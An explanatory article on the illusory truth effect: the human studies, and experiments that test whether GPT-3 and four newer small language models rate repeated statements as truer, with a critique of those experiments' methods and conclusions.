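# The illusory truth effect in language models

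## What the illusory truth effect is in people, and what it means for a language model

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to judge a statement as truer after earlier exposure to it, without new evidence. Psychologists study it with plausible statements that most people don't know to be true or false, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days." In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed American adults trivia of this kind for four seconds at a time and asked only how interesting each item was. A week later, without being told anything more about the statements, the same people rated their truth on a scale from 1 to 6. Ratings averaged 3.76 for statements they had never seen, 4.27 for those they had seen once, and 4.69 for those they had seen nine times.

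Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in far more repeated claims than any person does. Experiments are needed to find out whether repetition alone changes the models' answers, and most of the methods come from research on people.

### The human experiments

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977). In three sessions, two weeks apart, they gave college students 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and asked how certain they were that each was true or false. Some statements, both true (lithium is the lightest metal) and false (the capybara is the largest marsupial), appeared in every session. The average rating of these repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, with increases for both true and false ones. Ratings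 of the other statements did not change.

Many replications followed. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies and separated two ways of measuring the effect. The within-items measure compares a person's ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounters. The between-items measure compares ratings of repeated and new statements in the same session. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations within items and 0.53 between items.

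Those figures are probably somewhat high. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, analyzed 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they estimated a real but small effect of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), or roughly a quarter of a point on a scale like Hassan and Barber's.

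The effect also varies considerably with the set-up, and several of the variations have counterparts in experiments on models. Ye and colleagues put the effect at 0.41 for plain statements and 0.17 for news headlines. It was 0.47 when people only read or heard the statements at first exposure, and 0.10 when they had to judge whether the statements were true. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found that judging truth at first reading removed the effect altogether for advertising claims. Signs that a particular statement is false, such as a correction or an unreliable speaker, turned the average effect slightly negative in the pooled data. A general warning that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, and neither did wording. Paraphrased repetition (the same claim in different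 words, with no new support) had at least as large an effect as verbatim repetition, though only 16 of the 366 effect sizes came from paraphrases.

Further repetitions add less and less. Hassan and Barber's second experiment showed 57 people trivia statements up to 27 times, over more than an hour. New statements received an average truth rating of 3.64, and the averages after 1, 9, 18 and 27 showings were 4.26, 4.78, 4.72 and 4.87. Hassan and Barber call the growth logarithmic because a logarithmic curve fit the ratings better than a straight line did (a mean correlation of 0.56 against 0.47). But the gains shrank faster than a true logarithm would predict. On a logarithm, every doubling of encounters adds the same amount, so the 0.62 points gained from the first showing would have grown to about 2.1 by the ninth. The actual gain by then was 1.14. Half of the total gain came from the first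 showing, and there was no statistically significant gain after the ninth.

### Why repetition raises ratings of truth

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. Repetition makes a statement easier to take in. Ease and truth often go together, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth, and they are bad at noticing when it comes only from having seen the statement before. The best support for this explanation comes from experiments without repetition. Hassan and Barber cite studies in which people rated statements as truer when the type was easy to read or the speech was easy to understand. Ye and colleagues cite another in which the effect reversed after participants learned to associate ease with falsehood.

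*Truth by Repetition*, a 2019 review, lists rival explanations to fluency based on frequency, recognition, familiarity and coherent references. In the first three, which are closely related to fluency, people judge a claim by how often they think they have heard it, by recognising it, or by a vaguer sense of having come across it. The account based on coherent references (the "referential theory") differs more from fluency. It holds that a statement seems true when the things it mentions are well connected in memory, and that each repetition strengthens the links between, say, giraffes, gestation and 425 days. Hassan and Barber treat fluency as a product of these stronger links, which makes the two accounts hard to distinguish by experiment.

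Fluency, the ease of reading that repetition builds up, does not fully explain the effect. *Truth by Repetition … without repetition* reports two experiments with 468 participants, in which some people were told that certain statements were repeats, although they had not seen them before. They still judged those statements truer than the ones they were told were new. Real repetition had a larger effect, so fluency may still contribute. But part of the effect in people looks like an inference that a statement that keeps coming up probably has something to it. This inference does not require a feeling of ease, and it is easier to imagine in a language model than fluency is.

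The mere exposure effect is a separate phenomenon in which familiarity raises ratings in general, including liking, importance and interest, rather than truth specifically. Fluency may well contribute to it too. Its curve has a different shape, at least for liking. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which liking rose for about 62 exposures and then declined. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can also raise judgments of fakeness, so it does not simply make people think well of whatever they have seen before. An experimenter who asks only about truth cannot tell the illusory truth effect from mere exposure. Also collecting ratings of interest or importance shows whether only the truth ratings change.

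### When people already know better

Repeating a false statement can make people rate it as more true even when they know the correct answer. Psychologists had long assumed that the illusory truth effect applied only to statements people could not judge for themselves, because otherwise they would consult what they know. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) tested this assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*. They found that people who could correctly name the short pleated skirt worn by Scots still gave a higher rating to the statement that it is called a sari if they had read that statement before.

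In 2019, Fazio and two co-authors gave a reason to think that repetition might make even absurd claims more believable, although an earlier experiment with items such as "The Earth is a perfect square" had found no effect. Repetition might raise every statement by the same small amount on some internal scale, with people answering "true" only when a statement passes the midpoint. That increase would often be enough to change the answer for a borderline statement but not for an absurd one, so a yes-or-no question would miss the effect on absurd claims.

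Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, tested whether repetition makes absurd statements seem truer, using a fine-grained rating scale. Their 232 participants saw statements such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" five times each, then rated the truth of repeated and new statements from −50 to +50. New statements averaged −43.6 and repeated ones −41.2. Repetition therefore raised ratings by about two points on a 100-point scale, and participants on average still rated the repeated statements as clearly false. About 53% of participants showed the effect, while 28% rated the repeated statements as *falser* than the new ones.

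Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, have since reopened the argument about known falsehoods. They accept that repetition raises ratings, but dispute Fazio and colleagues' conclusion that people rely on fluency first and use their knowledge only if fluency does not settle the matter.

The disagreement is easiest to see in symbols. Let K be the probability that someone retrieves the relevant fact, F the probability that fluency decides the answer, and G the probability that a guess comes out as "true". If fluency acts first, the chance of calling a false statement true is

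F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G.

If knowledge acts first, it is

(1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G].

For obscure trivia, K is near zero and the two formulas give nearly the same probability. As K approaches 1, the probability approaches F under the fluency-first formula and zero under the knowledge-first formula.

Shechter and Klauer object to the 2015 analysis partly on technical grounds. Its knowledge-first model could not separate F from G, and it assumed that people retrieve a fact as readily from a false version of it as from the true one. Once both problems were fixed, the two models did about equally well on seven older data sets, so those data could not show which model was better. A new experiment with 198 people added falsehoods that almost everyone recognises as false. Repetition shifted people's judgments of these less (0.17 standard deviations) than their judgments of plausible falsehoods (0.25) or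 true statements (0.37), and only the knowledge-first model fitted the results. In a second experiment, a helpful hint before each statement made people much better at telling true from false but did not shrink the repetition effect. The knowledge-first model again did better than its rival, but it did not fit well.

Knowledge, then, probably weakens the effect when it is firm and comes quickly to mind. It has not been shown to abolish it.

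### Where a model can meet a repeated claim

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. For example, after "The gestation period of a giraffe is about", a model might give "15" a probability of 0.6 and "14" a probability of 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over thousands of other tokens.

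These probabilities depend on the model's parameters and on its context window. The parameters are billions of numbers that developers set during training. They adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts a huge body of text well, then adjust them further so that it gives useful answers. The context window is the text available to the model when it produces an answer, including the prompt, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. The parameters stay fixed in ordinary use, so a claim from yesterday's conversation affects today's only if the software copies it into the context window, as chatbots with a "memory" feature do.

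A claim can be repeated in a language model's training data or in its context window. If it appears thousands of times in the training data, each copy can slightly change the model's parameters, and the effect lasts and reaches everyone who uses the model. Outsiders can seldom count these copies because developers seldom publish the data. Repetition in the context window affects the model only while the text remains there. An experimenter can control the exact number of copies in the context window and run the same model on the same question with and without them. A psychologist cannot do the same with a person, because the effect of reading a statement cannot be removed at will.

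A model's prior answer is the one it gives from its training alone, before anyone shows it documents or claims. Many products do not rely on this answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and places them in the context window before the model answers. Chatbots that search the web work this way. Suppose a model's prior answer for the length of a giraffe's pregnancy is 425 days, and the search returns three pages that give 300 days and one that gives 425. This is a knowledge conflict, which is a contradiction between pieces of text in the context window or between that text and the model's prior answer. This example contains both kinds. The number of pages giving 300 days would be the same whether they drew on the records of three zoos or two of them copied a typing error from the third.

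### Three measures of credence, and one test

Perceived truth is something a person reports, and its equivalent in a language model is not obvious. Researchers have three candidates for it.

Researchers can ask the model to rate how true a statement is from 1 to 6, as they would ask a person, which makes the results easy to compare with human ones. But the rating is generated text and is sensitive to the wording of the question. A tendency to give higher numbers to familiar material would also look the same as a change in credence. This is the same problem as with mere exposure, and the same control applies.

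Researchers can also measure an answer probability, such as the probability the model gives to "true" rather than "false". This detects shifts too small to change the model's most likely answer. If repetition raises the probability of "true" for a false claim from 0.10 to 0.40, a system that always picks the most likely token will still answer "false", but one that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities will now be wrong four times in ten. Many commercial services do not provide these probabilities.

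The third candidate is the flip rate, the share of questions on which a model changes its prior answer after reading the material it is given. It is the closest of the three to what a user would notice, but also the crudest. The flip rate can be zero even when the material has moved the model toward a different answer, because the shift can be too small to change the answer it gives. Yes-or-no questions missed the effect of repetition on absurd claims in people for the same reason.

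None of these measures is a belief. A model may answer 300 days because the prompt reads like a request to report what the documents say. Its answer can therefore change without any change in its credence, if it has anything worth calling that.

Whatever the measure, a shift towards a repeated claim is a mistake only if the repetition added no evidence, and that is the test to put to each experiment. The arithmetic is simple. Take a claim that is as likely true as false, and a source four times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. A second report of the same quality, from a source that reached its conclusion separately, raises them to 16 to 1, or 0.94. This is independent corroboration, and anyone who ignored it would be making an error. If the second report is a bare copy of the first, the right probability is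 still 0.8. (A copier who checked the claim before passing it on falls somewhere in between.)

The classic human experiments pass this test easily. Hassan and Barber, for example, rotated the statements so that each was new to some participants and repeated for others, which meant that repetition carried no information about whether a statement was true. Experiments with documents are harder to judge. A model that changes its answer to 300 days based on the records of three zoos is using its evidence properly. If it changes its answer just as much because of one typing error and two copies of it, it shows repetition bias, a tendency to favour a claim because it appears more often in the context window. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to control both the number of documents and their origin, and give the model some way to find out that origin.

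## The first direct test: GPT-3 and 1,000 people, 2023

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) were the first to run the human experiment on a language model. They were looking for a substitute for human participants, and in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* they compared language models to the mice that biologists use to study drugs, which are useful despite their differences from people. Other researchers had already given models personality questionnaires and moral puzzles. Griffin and colleagues wanted to know whether something that influences people would change a model's answers in the same way. The illusory truth effect was a good first case because it influences people without evidence or argument.

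The experiment used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in November 2022. The model is very weak by the standards of 2026, so the experiment matters mainly for its method and the questions it left open.

### The statements and the ratings

The researchers wrote about 200 statements and kept 100 that they thought differed widely in truth, interest, sentiment and importance. Some are ordinary trivia ("Harrison and Harrison Ltd make pipe organs"). Others, such as "Mark Chapman assassinated JFK", are plainly wrong to anyone who knows the subject. Including these falsehoods let the researchers test whether repetition affects doubtful statements more than credible ones.

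Every participant, human or simulated, rated 32 statements and then another 32, each on one of four scales from 1 to 6. The scales measured truth (from "definitely false" to "definitely true"), sentiment (from "very sad" to "very cheerful"), interest and importance. In the second batch, 16 statements were new and 16 were repeats from the first, one for each possible pairing of an earlier scale with a later one. For example, a participant might rate the statement about pipe organs for interest and later for truth, as in the classic experiments, or for truth both times.

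Only three of each participant's 64 ratings bear directly on the main question. These are truth ratings of statements that the participant had first rated on a different scale. Across 1,000 participants, each statement received 30 such ratings, compared with 40 truth ratings when it was new. Like Hassan and Barber, the researchers rotated the statements between new and repeated, completing the rotation over every 100 participants, so any rise in truth ratings that repetition caused was a mistake.

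The researchers recruited the 1,000 people, all UK residents, online in February 2023. Participants saw one statement per screen and took about ten minutes in total, so only minutes passed between seeing a statement and seeing it again. The researchers rejected and replaced 9% of participants based on attention checks and completion times.

The 1,000 simulated participants were one model answering 1,000 pairs of prompts, which differed in their statements, scales and order. This is closer to one person taking the test 1,000 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, than to 1,000 different people taking it once.

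### How the model "remembered" a statement

People remember some of the first batch when they see the second. GPT-3 had no such memory, so Griffin and colleagues considered three ways of supplying one before choosing a fourth.

Separate prompts for the two batches could not have shown any effect, because nothing from the first would have carried over to the second. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on the statements, would have made a lasting change to its parameters. The researchers thought fine-tuning was worth trying some day, but felt it was closer to asking people about facts they had learned at school than to the standard experiment.

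They could also have used one long prompt, with the second task added below the model's first answers. They had no objection to this in principle, but GPT-3 rated a long list reliably only if it repeated each statement next to its rating. Every statement would then have appeared twice in the first phase, and the human participants would have had to see everything twice as well. The text would also have been very long for a model limited to 4,000 tokens for prompt and answer together.

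In the end, the researchers collected the first 32 ratings with one prompt, then began a second prompt with a recap of those ratings, which served as the model's "memory" of them. A typical line told the model that it had earlier rated the interest of "Most frogs are green" as 2, or quite uninteresting. The new list of statements to rate followed the recap. The only repetition was therefore within the second prompt, where a repeated statement appeared twice and a new one once.

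People had to rely on whatever they could recall, whereas GPT-3's recap was complete and exact and included the earlier rating. The recap also stated that the model had dealt with the statement before. Being told this can by itself raise people's ratings, as *Truth by Repetition … without repetition* found. GPT-3 received both a real repetition and a description of one, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. A recap that contained the statements but did not mention that the model had rated them earlier would have helped to separate the two.

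### How much the truth ratings rose

Most studies of people treat the illusory truth effect as a constant that repetition adds to every rating. Griffin and colleagues found that this did not fit their data, because statements that already seemed true rose less. They therefore fitted a straight line with two adjustable numbers:

r' = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's average rating when new, r' is its average rating after earlier exposure, and 3.5 is the midpoint of the scale. The offset is the rise in rating for a statement that starts at the midpoint. The tilt is the change in the rise for each point that r is above the midpoint, so a negative tilt means that repetition raises the ratings of doubtful statements more than those of credible ones.

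For truth, the offset was 0.26 in people (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.39) and 0.54 in GPT-3 (0.22 to 0.95). The tilt was −0.15 in people and −0.18 in GPT-3. All four numbers differed significantly from zero, even after correction for the 16 comparisons.

If a statement has an average truth rating of 2.5 when new, one point below the midpoint, its predicted rating when repeated is 2.5 + 0.26 + 0.15 = 2.91 for people and 2.5 + 0.54 + 0.18 = 3.22 for GPT-3. A statement that starts at 5.0 would rise much less, to 5.04 for people and 5.27 for GPT-3.

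The predicted rise disappears at a starting rating of about 5.2 in people, but nowhere on the scale in GPT-3. The line predicts that a statement GPT-3 first rated 6 would reach 6.09, which is above the scale's maximum, so it is only an approximation near the top. Some of GPT-3's negative slope may come from ratings that had no room to rise. GPT-3 called statements "definitely true" much more readily than people did, so its ratings would have hit this limit more often.

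The human offset of 0.26 is close to the quarter of a point that the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues implies for a scale like this. GPT-3's offset is twice as large, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment does not establish that the model was more susceptible than people. GPT-3's rise was also within the range found in other studies of people. In Hassan and Barber's study, participants' truth ratings rose by 0.51 points after a single earlier reading.

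### The two controls

Truth ratings could rise for reasons unrelated to truth, and using four scales let the researchers check for some of them. The table gives the offset for each scale. "Different scale first" means the participant had earlier rated the statement on one of the other three scales.

| Scale in the second batch | People, different scale first | GPT-3, different scale first | People, same scale first | GPT-3, same scale first |
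|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.26 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Interest | −0.03 | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Sentiment | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| Importance | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.16 | 0.15 |

Only the two truth offsets in the top left differ significantly from zero. This rules out the mere exposure effect as the cause of the rise in GPT-3's truth ratings, because if GPT-3 gave higher numbers to any text it had already seen, its ratings of interest, sentiment and importance would have risen too. The same holds for the people in the study, and few earlier experiments had checked this.

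GPT-3's tilt was −0.19 for both sentiment and importance. Neither confidence interval includes zero (−0.34 to −0.09 and −0.35 to −0.07), although Griffin and colleagues did not mark either tilt as significant. In people the tilts were −0.06 and −0.01. Earlier exposure thus moved the model's ratings on these two scales toward the middle, so that a statement with an importance of 1.5 rose to about 1.9 and one with 5.5 fell to about 5.1. The researchers' conclusion that GPT-3 showed the same pattern as people on every scale is therefore a little too strong. The model's tilt for truth was almost the same size, so it may be part of this general shift toward the middle and have little to do with truth.

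The numbers in the recap are one possible source of the pull. If a line of the prompt reports that the model gave a statement a 4 for interest, that 4 might draw the next rating toward it, whatever the scale. Could this have produced the rise in truth ratings as well? Suppose each rating moves a fraction w of the way toward the earlier number, and that these numbers average m, regardless of how true the statements seem. Then

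r' = r + w(m − r),

which is the researchers' line with a tilt of −w and an offset of w(m − 3.5). GPT-3's truth results give w = 0.18 and w(m − 3.5) = 0.54, so m would have to be 6.5. No set of ratings on a scale that stops at 6 can average 6.5. On the best estimates, then, something pushed the truth ratings up beyond any attraction to earlier numbers. The confidence intervals are too wide to settle the matter, since a tilt of −0.38 with an offset of 0.22 would need an average of only about 4.1.

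The other control used statements whose truth the participant had already rated in the first batch. Their truth ratings did not rise in people or in GPT-3. The human result fits the other experiments in which people judged truth at first reading. This control rules out the idea that repetition raises perceived truth whatever the task at first reading. The usual interpretation is that judging truth makes people draw on what they know and rely less on how easily a statement reads. Ye and colleagues note that this protection seems to fade after about two days. They also raise the simpler possibility that some people remember their earlier judgment and look for it when they answer again.

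GPT-3 may well have copied its earlier truth ratings, because the second prompt included each one right next to its statement. Copying would produce an offset of zero and a tilt of zero, and the actual figures were 0.00 and 0.02. For GPT-3, then, this control excludes only an effect strong enough to override an answer already in the prompt. The match with the human result is weak evidence that the same process was at work. The test would have been much better if the recap had left out the earlier ratings.

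### What GPT-3 knew, and how much its ratings varied

GPT-3 gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the highest possible, while people gave it 2.0. The model also rated the statement 5.5 for importance, against 3.0 from people, which raises doubts about what its ratings measured. This was among the largest disagreements between GPT-3 and the human participants. Across all 100 statements, their ratings correlated positively on every scale.

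Even so, GPT-3 is a poor subject for testing whether repetition can overcome knowledge. It gave the false statement that spiders have six legs the highest possible truth rating, so repetition could not raise that rating further. If firm knowledge weakens the effect in models, as it probably does in people, GPT-3's offset may be larger than a better-informed model's would be.

GPT-3's results also varied much more from one statement to the next. Its averages were scattered widely around the fitted line, whereas repetition had a very consistent effect in people. Griffin and colleagues mention this difference in the abstract of their July 2023 workshop version, *Large Language Models respond to Influence like Humans*. The wider scatter probably explains why the confidence interval for GPT-3's offset is 0.73 points wide and the one for people only 0.27, since both groups had the same number of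 participants and the same statements.

Using more statements, or statements from another source, would have helped with this. Adding more simulated participants would have done little, because the variation lies between statements. The researchers say they cannot be fully confident of getting the same result with a list someone else had written. They tried drawing sentences at random from Wikipedia, which would have been easier for others to reproduce, but found the sentences too similar.

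The confidence intervals also don't show whether the result applies to other models. They account for variation across statements and simulated participants, but every simulated participant was text-davinci-003. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, reused the 100 statements with four newer models and found that the result did not hold for all of them.

### Whether GPT-3 had training from human feedback

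Griffin and colleagues describe text-davinci-003 as a model trained purely on language data, with no training from human feedback. If that were right, the illusory truth effect would have come only from learning to predict text. This would fit one of their proposed explanations, that the model had picked up traces of the effect from human writing.

OpenAI's own documents suggest otherwise. *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, puts text-davinci-003 under "InstructGPT models" and the original GPT-3 model, davinci, under "Base GPT models". In July 2023, OpenAI announced a replacement in *GPT-4 API general availability*, calling it "an InstructGPT-style model, trained similarly to text-davinci-003".

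Unlike the original GPT-3, the InstructGPT models were trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the method. People write examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI adjusts the language model's parameters so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

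That description is about ten months older than text-davinci-003, and OpenAI added in a footnote that the versions its customers were using were trained slightly differently. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the most explicit evidence on the model itself. It reports that text-davinci-003 had the full procedure, including the reward model, whereas its predecessor, text-davinci-002, learned only from human demonstrations and highly scored samples. Scale AI provided the human feedback and had a commercial reason to advertise that, but its account agrees with OpenAI's classification, so the statement in Griffin and colleagues' paper is almost certainly wrong.

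The error doesn't change the measurements, but it means that text prediction is no longer the only possible source of the effect. People who rank answers may, for example, prefer ones that agree with the prompt, and training on their rankings could then make a model more likely to accept a claim it has just read. The training could also have made the model less likely to accept such claims, since OpenAI reports that human feedback made its models more truthful. The feedback stage used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, and OpenAI sees it mainly as bringing out abilities that GPT-3 already had. Text prediction may therefore still account for most of the effect Griffin and colleagues found.

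The obvious check would have been to give the same prompts to davinci, the base model, though it might have had trouble following such long instructions. OpenAI shut down both models on January 4, 2024, so outside researchers can no longer make the comparison.

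## Repeated posts in a simulated social media feed, 2026

In September 2026, Bouleimen and colleagues at the University of Zurich gave the 100 statements from the GPT-3 experiment to four newer models to find out whether language models can stand in for people in simulations of social media. In these simulations, each model plays a user who reads, comments on and reshares posts, while researchers study how a false claim spreads or test ways to stop it. If simulated users don't respond to repetition as real ones do, the simulation may give a wrong estimate of how far the claim will spread.

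Repetition raised truth ratings by about a point on a seven-point scale in two of the models and hardly changed them in the other two.

### Five feeds, then four ratings

The models were Google's Gemma-3-4b, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. All four are small and fast, which makes them suitable for simulations with many users.

The prompt described the model as a Twitter/X user who could reshare, comment on or ignore each post. The model then received five feeds of four posts, one after another. One statement appeared in every feed, at a random position, while the other 15 posts appeared once each. After the fifth feed, the model rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 in the same conversation. On the truth scale, 1 meant "definitely false", 4 "uncertain" and 7 "definitely true". In other runs, the model rated importance, interest or sentiment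 instead.

Each statement was the repeated post in ten different sets of feeds, and the researchers ran every set three times. Again, every statement was new in some runs and repeated in others. The researchers also ran Gemma, Qwen and Llama at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. They collected 336,000 ratings in total and discarded 155, nearly all because GPT-5-nano refused to rate a claim or kept commenting as if it were still reading its feed.

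This design avoids the main weakness of the GPT-3 experiment. The model saw the repeated statement in the conversation itself. There was no recap indicating that it had seen the statement before, and no earlier rating it could copy.

The model's own reactions, however, stayed in the context window. In one example conversation in the paper, the model ignored a claim about women with unusual color vision three times, reshared it twice and then rated it 5 for truth. The rating may partly reflect consistency with the resharing. In reply to another post, the same model wrote that the orange-tufted spiderhunter is a bird, not a fish. This amounts to judging truth at first reading, which weakens the illusory truth effect in people. Having the model only read the feeds would have separated the effect of repetition from the effect of these reactions.

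### Four models and four labels

The table shows how much higher or lower each model rated statements when they were repeated than when they were new. The estimates come from a statistical model that allows for differences between statements and between feeds.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.977 | +0.607 | +0.083 | +0.699 | Illusory truth effect |
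| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.012 | +1.184 | +0.534 | +0.380 | Mere exposure effect |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.097 | −0.149 | −0.107 | −0.322 | Small illusory truth effect, inverted mere exposure effect |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.041 (not significant) | +0.003 (not significant) | −0.256 | −0.080 | No effect |

The labels depend on how the change in a model's truth ratings compares with the changes on the other three scales. Gemma is labeled as showing a "genuine" illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's, but its importance ratings rose even more, so the researchers attribute the whole pattern to familiarity. Llama's truth ratings rose by a tenth of a point while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly, and the researchers suggest that the drop in its interest ratings may reflect mild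 skepticism or habituation.

### Which statements moved most

Averages hide a large difference between doubtful and credible statements. To show it, the researchers fitted the same kind of line as Griffin and colleagues had, with the midpoint moved to 4 for the longer scale. At a temperature of 1, Gemma's line for truth is

r' = r + 0.868 − 0.365 × (r − 4),

where r and r' are again the average ratings when new and when repeated. A statement that starts at 2 ("probably false") rises to 2 + 0.868 + 0.73, or about 3.6, which is not far from "uncertain". One that starts at 6 ("probably true") goes only to about 6.1. Repetition therefore helped the claims that Gemma had most reason to doubt.

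Statements rated near the top of the scale have little room to rise, which could produce a slope like this, and the GPT-3 experiment did not rule this out. Bouleimen and colleagues refitted their lines without the statements that had averaged more than 6 when new, and the results barely changed. Repetition also compressed Gemma's ratings of importance (slope −0.550) and interest (−0.352), so the effect is not specific to truth.

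The tilt also helps explain why Llama's average rise in truth ratings was only 0.097 when its offset was 0.258. The offset applies to statements that start at 4, but Llama rated new statements higher than the other models did, at 4.6 on average. With a tilt of −0.149, starting 0.6 above the midpoint reduces the expected rise by about 0.09, to 0.17. At the lower temperature the tilt was steeper (−0.225), and the same calculation gives about 0.13. The remaining gap is small and presumably comes from the different ways the two analyses average the ratings.

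### Whether the labels hold up

Gemma's results would not have met the stricter test that Griffin and colleagues set in 2023, which required truth ratings to rise while ratings on the other scales did not. Gemma's ratings rose on all four scales, and the rise for sentiment was more than two thirds as large as the rise for truth. The Zurich researchers reason that mere exposure should raise every scale about equally, so any extra rise for truth must be a separate effect. That argument is reasonable, but it means that whether a result counts as an illusory truth effect depends on how much more the truth ratings rise than the others.

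The gap between truth and importance is partly due to different starting ratings. Gemma rated new statements 4.49 for importance and 3.82 for truth on average, and its ratings rose less when they started higher. The offsets remove this difference by comparing the scales from the same starting point. At a temperature of 1, Gemma's offset was 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance. At the lower temperature, it was 0.92 for truth and 0.82 for importance, a difference well within the uncertainty.

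Seen this way, Gemma and Qwen look similar, since in both models repetition raised ratings of truth and importance by similar amounts and ratings of interest and sentiment by less. Qwen's offsets at a temperature of 1 were 0.91 for truth and 1.00 for importance. Calling one model's result an illusory truth effect and the other's a mere exposure effect presents a small difference as a difference in kind.

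The researchers classed ten of the 100 statements as neither true nor false, since most are opinions, such as "Slavery is evil" and "Bob Dylan is not a good singer". Repetition did not significantly change Gemma's truth ratings for these statements (−0.10), but it raised their sentiment ratings by 0.73. Gemma was therefore not just giving higher ratings to anything it had seen before. Importance ratings did not rise either, so truth and importance again moved together. Ten statements are too few to support a firm conclusion, and some may already have had high truth ratings before they were repeated.

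Llama was the only model that passed the 2023 test, with a rise so small that few users would notice it. At a temperature of 1, its importance and interest ratings did not change significantly, and only the fall in sentiment differed from the pattern in people and GPT-3.

GPT-5-nano's result is easier to interpret. Its line for truth is almost flat, with a tilt of 0.001 and an offset of −0.063 (95% confidence interval −0.147 to 0.020). Repetition did not raise truth ratings for statements that the model rated false or for those in the middle of the scale, where a weak effect should have been clearest.

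The researchers suggest that training decisions, rather than size or model family alone, determine how susceptible a model is. They may be right, but comparing four models from four companies cannot establish this, because the models differ in size, data and training all at once. Comparing several sizes of Gemma or Qwen would be a better test, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Temperature and the rest of the feed

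Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 made practically no difference, changing no model's truth offset by more than 0.05. The researchers add that the models' answers were effectively deterministic, with the same prompt getting the same rating each time, even at the higher setting. Their evidence for this is weaker, because it is a near-zero estimate of the variation between repeated runs, which only captures shifts common to all the ratings in a run. Random changes in single ratings between runs would have counted as unexplained variation, which was large.

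Repetition, the rating scale and the choice of model together explained 6.4% of the variance in ratings. Differences between statements explained 24.3%, and differences between sets of feeds explained 25.3%. By this measure, the posts around a claim affected its rating about as much as the claim's content did, and far more than repetition did.

The 6.4% is compatible with a substantial effect of repetition, because only a quarter of the ratings were of repeated statements and individual ratings typically lay about two points from the average. Under those conditions, even a rise of one full point for every repeated statement would account for only about 4% of the variance. The figure for the feeds matters more in practice, because an experimenter who used a single feed could easily mistake the influence of the other posts for an effect of repetition. The design cannot show what in the feeds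 was responsible, which might be the subjects of the other posts, how absurd they were, or the model's comments on them.

### Models as stand-ins for people

Researchers who simulate misinformation have good reason to want this bias in their models. If they are testing whether a platform should limit how often a post reappears, simulated users who are unaffected by repetition will make the limit look useless. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma currently comes closest to the human effect and may suit such simulations best.

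Their own numbers support the claim better for Llama. No people read these feeds, so the nearest comparison is with the 1,000 human participants from 2023, who rated the same statements. The table gives the offsets, measured at a temperature of 1 for Llama and Gemma.

| Scale | People, one earlier showing | Llama, five showings | Gemma, five showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
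| Importance | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Interest | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Sentiment | −0.04 | −0.23 | 0.59 |

Llama's tilt for truth also matches the human one, at −0.15. The match is partly coincidental, because people used a six-point scale and had seen each statement only once before. Stretching their scale to seven points would raise their truth offset to about 0.31. In Hassan and Barber's experiment, nine showings raised truth ratings 1.8 times as much as one did, which would put the human offset below 0.6 after five showings, between Llama and Gemma. On the other three scales, Llama is closer to people throughout.

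*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) gives more general reasons for caution about Gemma. It tested how well 45 models predict the share of people who choose each answer in 20 sets of survey questions and experiments. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than assuming that people choose every answer equally often. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. The base version of Gemma-3-4b, which lacks the later training that makes a model follow instructions, scored −0.65. Scores rose steadily with model size, which counts against relying on very small models, but Bouleimen and colleagues cite other work in which larger models were no better at imitating how people write on social media.

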